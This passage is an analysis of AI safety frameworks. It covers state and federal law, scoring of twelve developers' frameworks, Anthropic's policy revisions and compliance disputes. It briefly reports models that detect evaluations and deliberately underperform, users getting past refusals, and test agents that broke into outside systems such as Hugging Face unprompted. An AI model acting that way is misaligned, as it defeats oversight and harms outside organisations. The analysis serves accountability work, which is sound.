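Congress could still replace the state laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted at the end of November.

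The most important bill for safety frameworks is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It has the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

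On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. The bill would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

If the revised bill passes, somebody will have to decide which state laws are "more protective". New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is plainly stricter than 15 days, but it is much less clear whether a state duty to describe ten subjects in detail protects people more than a federal duty to describe eight and submit to an audit.

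### Documents that nobody has to follow

Before any of these laws, the main standard was a set of promises that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, to explain how it would keep risks below them, and to publish its approach. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds, with input from trusted outsiders such as its home government where appropriate. No regulator could enforce these promises, but they shaped the EU code and the state laws, which follow much of the same outline.

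METR's "Common Elements" is useful for spotting a subject that a framework leaves out, such as security against theft. But METR compiled the document from existing practice, so matching it shows only that a company's framework resembles those of its competitors.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published technical reports on how to test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The Forum is the AI industry's closest equivalent to the Nuclear Energy Institute. Its reports are guidance for specialists, though, and a company couldn't submit one as its own framework just by adding its name.

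METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which came from outside the industry, is much closer to a template. It is written from the point of view of an imaginary developer and is based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU code, and secondarily on "Common Elements" and SB 53. A small developer could adapt it much as Entergy adapted the nuclear template at Palisades. Unlike NEI's text, which the NRC endorsed, METR's example is a research organisation's draft without official standing.

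### Are the threats to AI "well-understood"?

NRC staff trusted the controls in their guide because they considered the underlying threats and countermeasures "well-understood". Without a similar reason to trust the reference standard, matching a plan to it doesn't show that the plan is adequate.

The EU code claims nearly the opposite, that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". It also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. A framework can therefore match the code without giving anyone the assurance that the NRC drew from its catalogue.

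The NRC's reasoning applies better to some of the risks that frameworks are meant to control than to others, and it applies best to theft of a model's weights. Weights are computer files, and security specialists have spent decades stopping intruders and dishonest employees from copying files. The code can therefore list specific measures, and it refers companies to international standards and a RAND report on securing weights. A reviewer could check this part of a framework roughly as NRC staff checked Palisades, although a capable attacker may still get through defences that match the list.

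People understand the danger of biological weapons fairly well, but it is much harder to say how much a model adds to it. A model may answer hard questions about viruses correctly and still not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Safeguards are also hard to judge on paper because, after a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, users look for phrasings that get past the refusal. The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against such attempts but doesn't define how many successful attempts are too many.

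The reasoning is weakest for a model that evades its developer's control, because even the test results may be misleading. The code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Nuclear standards never had to address this problem, since a valve works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. The code also gives an example of a countermeasure that can backfire. Training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify.

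Nuclear plants also differ less from one another, and change less from year to year, than AI models do. A control that suited a pump controller in 2010 probably still suited it in 2015. But a developer's next model may do things that no previous model could, so the code requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models every six months unless little has changed.

Comparing AI with an ideal version of nuclear security would be a mistake. Plants had far more digital assets than the nuclear template allowed for, so "well-understood" was too confident a description even there. But that error was about the amount of work, and nobody later found that the plants had misunderstood what a firewall does. For AI, some of the uncertainty is about whether the safeguards work at all.

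AI standards therefore seem mature enough for a reviewer to compare how companies protect model weights, report incidents and assign responsibility. But a company whose framework matches the standards could still fail to catch a model that was hiding what it could do.

### Should anyone write a template now?

SB 53 refers to "industry-consensus best practices", and the code defines best practice as what providers accept. If no public body writes down what a good framework contains, the largest companies' practices will become the standard, and outsiders will have had little chance to object to them.

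A template would probably help smaller developers most. A company with three safety staff could start from METR's example and spend its time on testing, rather than spend months working out which tests to run and what to record. A shared layout would also help outsiders notice when a company had left something out.

Writing a template early can also expose its mistakes early. A single correction can then reach every company, as happened when NEI fixed its section on records.

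The main argument against templates is that they stay in use for years. The nuclear industry was still using its April 2010 text in 2024. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made a similar complaint about a proposed federal law that would stop states from acting for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A template that tied safeguards to a score on a particular test could be out of date as soon as most new models passed the test.

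Copying would also deprive outsiders of the information they now get when one company promises to halt development under certain conditions and another doesn't. A number in a template could become a target, as Fingleton argued had happened with radiation doses in Britain. A developer that would have chosen a stricter threshold might settle for the published one, because nobody could criticize it for doing so.

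These objections are strong against a template for thresholds but much weaker against one for evidence. If every company had to report its tests in the same format, with the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and the results of skilled humans on the same tasks, careless tests would be easier to spot. Such a format wouldn't commit anyone to today's view of which abilities are dangerous. The code's model report already goes some way toward this. For security against theft, a list of controls with a rule for alternatives also seems reasonable now, because the controls are familiar and companies can test them.

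An expiry date would reduce the danger of freezing the rest. The Commission already sets such dates when it replaces a harmonized standard, and a template for AI frameworks could lapse after a year unless renewed. The code instead requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", a term whose meaning changes over time, so a company can't comply for long by copying an old document. Reviewers can't check compliance by comparing documents, because they have to know what the best developers are doing at the time.

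## Scoring published AI safety frameworks against criteria

No regulator has to approve an AI developer's safety framework, so the closest equivalent to the NRC's section-by-section review comes from outsiders who score frameworks on their own initiative. The most detailed scoring is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria and published the supporting passages, their reasons and suggestions for improvement for each of the 780 scores.

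An outsider can therefore repeat the comparison, which isn't possible for Palisades.

### A yardstick from older industries

The criteria come from a 2025 paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management methods from nuclear power, aviation and banking. Campos and two of his co-authors also worked on the scoring, so the assessors partly wrote their own reference standard. The nuclear industry wrote its own template too, but NRC staff questioned and corrected it before they used it. SaferAI's criteria haven't had that kind of official scrutiny, although many of them include practices that AI experts supported in a 2023 survey.

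The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Dimension | What the assessors looked for |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Coverage of known risks, a search for unknown ones, and step-by-step accounts of how harm could happen |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, and thresholds that put the limit into practice |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and monitoring |
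| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, and who checks |

Under the second dimension, which is the most technical, a company should first state how much risk it will accept, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. It should then write if-then rules. If a model becomes good enough at some dangerous task, its safeguards must reach a matching level, such as blocking 99% of attempts to get around its refusals. Finally, the company should explain why following these rules keeps the risk within the limit.

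Stelling and colleagues call this an "aspirational benchmark". They chose the level of assurance people might expect from a dangerous industry, without assuming that AI companies could reach it yet.

The scoring covered only the frameworks and excluded other documents, such as the reports that companies publish with new models. A framework is a commitment for the future, whereas a company that ran a test once may never run it again. Excluding other documents also keeps large companies from gaining an advantage just by publishing more.

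### One criterion, two companies

Each criterion has a short checklist and a scale of seven scores. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for barely acknowledging it and 25% for a partial treatment. It gets 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 75% for substantial detail with only minor gaps. The top two scores are 90% and 100%. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than optional ones ("we may consider").

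One criterion is whether the company involves external auditors. Ideally, independent reviewers with enough access would examine the company's risks, its safeguards and whether it follows its framework.

Amazon scored 50%. The assessors quoted its statement that it works with "specialized firms and academics to red-team our models" (attack them to find weaknesses). They noted that Amazon didn't say whether these testers would be as independent as auditors.

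Anthropic scored 75%. It promised to seek outside expert advice and to commission a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it had followed its policy's main procedural commitments. The assessors took off marks because the review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and because Anthropic didn't say how much the reviewers could see.

Anthropic's promise is clearly closer to an audit, so the order seems right. Amazon's 50% looks generous, because people who attack a model can find out whether it gives dangerous answers but not whether Amazon follows its own framework.

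To find how much a criterion counts, one multiplies the weights above it. External audit makes up half of the audit score, audit makes up 20% of governance, and governance makes up 25% of the total:

0.50 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.025

The criterion is worth 2.5% of the total, so the 25-point difference between the two companies changes the gap between their overall scores by only about 0.6 of a percentage point. For a few criteria, a company can also earn full credit in another way, such as through outside verification instead of its own proof.

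### Scores from 8% to 34%

The scores in the March 2026 version of the paper are:

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
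| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver (South Korea) | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere (Canada) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The first version, from December 2025, gave scores from 8% to 35%. The later version gives the top score as 34% in its main text, but a table in its appendix still has 35% and totals for several other companies that differ slightly from those in the main text. No company overtook another between the two sets of figures.

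Companies scored lowest on dangers that nobody has listed yet, and none scored above 10% for promising to look for new kinds of risk before releasing a model. OpenAI's first framework included a team effort to do this, but the company later dropped that effort.

Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. OpenAI, for instance, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it held back a model, so almost any decision could be consistent with the definition.

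The companies were also vague about what their safeguards have to achieve. None scored above 10% for setting a numerical threshold for safeguards against misuse. For measures against a model that escapes its developer's control, the median score was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. These descriptions may be an honest account of the science, but readers can't tell from them whether a company would be ready in time.

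The frameworks also had basic gaps in governance. Nine of the twelve scored zero on having an executive risk officer. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, although a company could write such a promise with little effort.

Several companies also tied their safeguards to what competitors do. Anthropic wrote that if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would add little to the danger. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. One careless company could therefore lower the standard for the others. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards.

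These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with good internal practices and a thin document will score badly. Stelling and colleagues reply that a company should be willing to publish the practices they looked for. That is reasonable for a document that outsiders are supposed to rely on, but a score of 20% is still weak evidence of how safe the company's models are.

### Combining the best of every framework

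According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. This "peer ceiling" is a useful answer to the complaint that the criteria are too demanding, because at least one company had already published each of the promises counted in that score.

On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42 had the only fully developed management risk committee. Amazon described its security in nearly three pages, including its encryption standards, and Cohere gave the clearest account of how it decides which risks to work on first. The leading developers could learn from these examples, but a company far from building a dangerous model can also make bold promises easily, because it doesn't expect to have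 to keep them soon.

The 51% seems to contain a mistake. The ceiling is supposed to combine the best score on each criterion, but the figure for risk analysis, 28%, is simply OpenAI's total for that dimension. The appendix divides risk analysis into two parts. Setting a limit on risk has a weight of 35% and a ceiling of 23%, and putting the limit into practice has a weight of 65% and a ceiling of 48%. Combining them gives:

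0.35 × 23% + 0.65 × 48% = about 39%

This correction raises the overall ceiling from 51% to about 54%. The change is small, but it affects one of the paper's arguments. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good practices exist but few companies adopt them. In risk analysis, they found a gap of only 11 points between ceiling and median, and suggested that good methods may not exist yet. The corrected gap is 22 points, still the smallest of the four, so their explanation could be right, but companies could also improve their risk analysis considerably by copying each other.

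### Letter grades

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had earlier proposed a simpler method. The rubric, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has seven criteria and 21 indicators. An assessor grades each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

The seven criteria cover whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can find out. These are close to the questions of adequacy and implementation that the NRC's desk review left largely to others. A criterion such as "credibility" lets an expert consider whether a threshold is too high, which SaferAI's assessors couldn't do. But two experts could easily disagree about what deserves a B. Alaga and colleagues published sample grades only to illustrate the method,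 so they don't show how often experts would disagree.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. Its July edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Safety frameworks are only one of these areas, and the others are risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mostly on public policies, research and company disclosures, plus a survey the institute sent to the companies.

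The institute converts grades to numbers on the scale US universities use, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. No company got better than a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got Fs.

The four companies that didn't answer the survey were Alibaba and the three that received an F. A company that neglects safety may well ignore a questionnaire about it, but the reviewers also had less information about these companies. The published grades don't distinguish poor safety practice from a failure to answer the survey.

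| | Stelling and colleagues | Alaga and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they grade | Frameworks only | Frameworks only | Company practices in six areas |
| Companies | 12 | None, apart from illustrative samples | 9 |
| Detail | 65 criteria | 7 criteria, 21 indicators | 37 indicators |
| Result | Percentages | A to F | A to F, with a number out of 4 |
| Main advantage | Readers can check each score | Experts can judge quality | Covers more than promises |

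### Would two assessors agree?

One SaferAI researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the group discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it isn't the same as two people reaching the same score independently. Stelling and colleagues don't report how often the researchers initially disagreed.

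The paper's inconsistencies give a rough idea of how much its scores can vary. It scores G42's promise of internal audits at 10% in one passage, 25% in another and 50% in the appendix. On whether a company commits to halting development when its safeguards fall short, OpenAI and Meta each score 50% in the main text, but OpenAI scores 25% and Meta 75% in the appendix table. None of these three companies revised its framework during the assessment, so revisions don't explain the differences.

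Some of the figures are probably left over from earlier drafts. Even so, the same researchers changed their scores for the same documents by 25 points or more. Meta's commitment shows how this can happen. Meta clearly promises to stop if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. An assessor could give it 75% because the promise is clear, or 50% because the condition is narrow.

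Overall scores are more stable than scores on single criteria, because a 25-point change on one criterion moves the total by at most 1.25 points, and usually by less than one. Overall scores are therefore probably accurate to within a few points, but a single criterion's score is better read as one careful reader's opinion, together with the quotation beside it.

Scores from different organisations differ more. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind higher. The main reason is that SaferAI counted only the framework, where Meta made firmer promises, while the other two also count research and reports on particular models. An investor who saw only one of these rankings could easily misjudge which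 company takes more care.

### Choosing the weights

Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria by their own view of what matters. Other weights are just as defensible, and some change how the frameworks rank.

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its high score for governance. If governance counted for 15% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%. If governance didn't count at all, G42 would drop from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI would still be well ahead of everyone else, and Naver and Cohere would still be last.

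The broad groups are therefore more reliable than the exact ranks. It is fair to say that Anthropic and OpenAI promise more than the others, but whether Anthropic's framework is better than OpenAI's depends on how much one cares about governance.

### Good promises and good writing

SaferAI's method mostly prevents vague writing from scoring well just because it is hard to find fault with. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero for security, while Amazon scored 74% for its three pages. Amazon's detail deserves credit because it is easier to check. For example, an auditor could find out whether Amazon uses the encryption it named.

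A few criteria are easier to satisfy with statements alone. xAI scored 50% for "tone from the top" partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing its models, which any company could say. This has little effect on the total score because the criterion is worth less than 1% of it.

Companies can also lose marks for being candid. Anthropic scored lower on external audit partly because it said the review would cover procedure and not substance. G42 promised annual external audits "to verify compliance with the Framework" and scored 90%. Those audits may be just as narrow, but G42 didn't say so. A company could try to raise its score by deleting such a caveat, without changing the audit.

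A more basic limitation is that the assessors checked only whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company could set its danger threshold so high that no model ever reaches it and still score well for having one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. Like the NRC's desk review, their method mainly tests conformity, though against a more demanding standard.

Each company can also learn from the published suggestions what to write for a better score, so higher scores in later years might only show that companies had copied the suggestions.

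### What an average can hide

The NRC's reviewers marked each section of a nuclear plan as acceptable or not, so a licensee couldn't make up for a missing section on incident response by writing well about training. Under a weighted average, a company can offset a low score on almost any criterion with high scores on others.

Consider the commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. Many of the other promises depend on it, because without it a company could reach its danger threshold, find that its safeguards don't work, and carry on. Its share of SaferAI's total is:

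0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.0325

A framework that was perfect in every other way but had no such commitment would score 96.75%. Here are two less extreme examples, with invented scores:

| | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the commitment to halt | 0% | 50% |
| Score on each of the other criteria | 60% | 50% |
| Weighted average | 0.9675 × 60% = 58% | 50% |
| Checklist that requires at least 50% on the commitment to halt | Reject | Accept |

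A's average score is eight points higher than B's, but someone who relied on the company to stop in an emergency would be better off with B.

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which earned 50% for its commitment to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3, which removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Many readers would consider that the most important change in the document, but if the score on this criterion had fallen to zero and nothing else had changed, Anthropic's total would have dropped by only 1.6 points, to about 33%.

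Alaga and colleagues include a formula in a footnote that multiplies category scores instead of adding them. A zero in any category makes the result zero, so a missing essential is hard to overlook. But multiplication also exaggerates small differences between low scores, and letter grades have no natural numerical values to multiply.

An accept-or-reject checklist has the opposite weakness. If it required a real process for finding unknown risks, all twelve companies would fail, and readers would not learn which was better. If it required a score of 50% on the commitment to halt, four would pass, including xAI, which wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". It is probably best to publish the average beside a short list of essential criteria and mark which ones each company fails to meet. Assessors would have to argue about what belongs on the list, but they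 already make that decision less visibly when they choose weights.

### Frameworks that change after scoring

Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version before Stelling and colleagues had finished revising their paper, so their highest score is for the old version. They say this in a footnote, but a reader who sees only the ranking could miss it.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the assessment, and the researchers scored them again. In February 2025 xAI had committed to letting outside teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially speeding up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024, and replaced this with "historical rates". Both companies lost marks.

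These comparisons may be the most valuable use of scoring. When the criteria stay the same, a weaker promise gets a lower score, even if the company announces the new version as an improvement. Neither company published a clear reason for its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more freedom. Anthropic did explain its version 3 at length.

Keeping 780 judgements up to date is hard, though. In the appendix, the researchers still praise Google DeepMind for naming three councils that oversee its decisions, although they report elsewhere that the company had removed the names.

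### Assessors with an interest

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection several times. G42's rank doesn't have to reflect favouritism, since people who know the criteria are likely to help a client write a document that meets them. But G42 got the highest score of any company on external audit for a promise much like Anthropic's. An assessor with no connection to G42 would have been more convincing.

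The Future of Life Institute says in its two-page summary that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. An organisation trying to change what companies do might choose indicators on which they do badly, or emphasise the worst results. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), a Reuters story about the previous edition, repeated the institute's phrase "far short of emerging global standards" near the top.

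Having outside reviewers assign the grades reduces this problem, but the institute still selects the reviewers, the indicators and much of the evidence. The nuclear template had the opposite bias, because the companies that would have to pay for security wrote it. These interests don't prove that a particular judgement is wrong, but they are good reasons to look at the evidence behind it.

This kind of pressure seems to get some companies to share more. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of that edition, reported that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time. Five did so again in 2026.

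Some developers have also argued against the firm commitments that the assessors reward. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, explaining version 3 of the company's framework, argued that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. If a company has promised to stop at a certain threshold, its staff have a reason to conclude that a model hasn't reached it. Giving higher marks for firmer promises could strengthen that incentive.

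Cohere disagrees about which risks belong in a framework. Its own concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Cohere considers the research on catastrophic risks immature, and objects that studies of biological weapons don't systematically compare AI models with other sources of information, such as the internet. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 10% for justifying what it left out, because it made these claims without citing the studies it had in mind.

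Part of Cohere's last place therefore comes from a disagreement about the standard, which more careful scoring wouldn't settle. Cohere's overall score of 8% should matter little to a reader who agrees with the company about catastrophic risks. For a reader who disagrees, Cohere's open statement that it isn't preparing for those risks is a better reason to worry than the score.

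## Checking whether AI developers follow their frameworks

A framework is a set of promises, even if it scores well. To check whether a developer keeps them, an outsider has to know which promises bind the company, which version of the framework applied at the time, and how much the company lets anyone see.

### Which promises are binding

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large AI developer can break the law by failing to follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

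A developer can publish more than one safety framework. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions, such as California's, to the compliance documents. Anthropic could therefore probably break a promise in the policy without violating California law, unless the compliance framework contains the same promise.

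Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised Anthropic's compliance framework for having no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its own models, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach the risks of internal use, but does not require them to commit to any particular limit.

### Who can change a framework

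Unlike a nuclear licensee, Anthropic can weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy without outside approval. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version and a list of the changes by the day it takes effect.

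The company issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026. Many of the changes were minor, and some made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Other changes made the policy easier to follow around the time that Anthropic had to meet it. The first two columns below come from the change log that Anthropic (2026) publishes and from later accounts of the policy:

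| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The interval between tests of a model's abilities rose from three months to six | Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late |
| May 2025 | The security standard called ASL-3 no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month |
| February 2026 | A higher threshold for automating AI research replaced the old one | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old one |

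Each change may have been sensible. Anthropic argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed tests and described the change on insiders as minor. It was also already publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, even though it had concluded that the model fell below the old threshold. But if nuclear licensees could lengthen their own inspection intervals after missing an inspection, they would have very few violations.

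Outsiders know about these changes because Anthropic disclosed them. A developer that kept no change log might look more consistent.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy used if-then rules, under which the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with two lists, one of what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, are now only on the industry list.

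Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons for the change. The company's thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

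Anthropic also expected that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the report's highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace of AI development.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that their first reaction was "rather negative". They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would cite Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

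Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", and the second added a broader exception for when competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund became more positive on a closer reading, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They preferred an honest account of what the company would do to a commitment it wouldn't follow.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

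Anthropic's one remaining conditional promise is to delay if it has a model that could automate AI research, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it can stop sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so this promise may seldom apply.

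Williams and Freund are probably right that a modest promise is more useful to readers than a bold one the company would abandon, but the old pledge was easier to check. Outsiders can usually see whether a company has stopped releasing models, but they would find it much harder to judge whether its argument for continuing is "strong".

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on. One goal was to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic deserves credit for setting a fairly specific goal, but it also ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

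Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged the same problem with the company's reports, which run to hundreds of pages. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote in September (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Apple joined the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed.

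OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

As with the framework scores, a zero meant only that the company had published no evidence of keeping the promise, and it may have had good reasons for not describing its defences. NRC inspectors can look at defences that the public can't see. But the White House commitments didn't provide for inspectors, so even a careful study could only measure what companies chose to disclose.

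### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as having "High" cyber capability under its framework. The group argued that this rating required safeguards to prevent the model from working against OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

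OpenAI answered that it had complied. On its reading, the rating triggered those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and OpenAI didn't think this one could. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

Even someone with every test result would have had to decide what the sentence in the framework meant. Nuclear inspectors and licensees had the same difficulty at Beaver Valley, but the NRC could settle the question there. OpenAI wrote the sentence in its framework and was also the first to interpret it.

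### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents when some of them, without being asked to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other disclosures followed, including one about an Australian government website. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The company told Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and later retreated from that letter, according to Calvin's list.

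In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, who called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A court has yet to test these allegations.

The incidents concern at least two kinds of promise. One is to keep models contained during testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) and on monitoring models during training and tests. If a company describes a sealed test environment but its staff leave a connection open, that is a failure of implementation, like a missing barrier at a nuclear plant.

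The other is to act when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and here the framework itself may be the problem. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. In February Anthropic removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which had only been under assessment. A model could therefore break into several companies' systems without crossing any of these thresholds.

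An agent that leaves its test environment and attacks other computers has taken what would be an early step in many of the disasters that frameworks are supposed to prevent. Anthropic might reply that the policy is meant for catastrophes and that the company deals with ordinary hacking elsewhere, but that reply is fair only about the damage done this time.

### Releases that companies held back

There is also evidence that companies restrain themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build software that blocks dangerous questions and answers.

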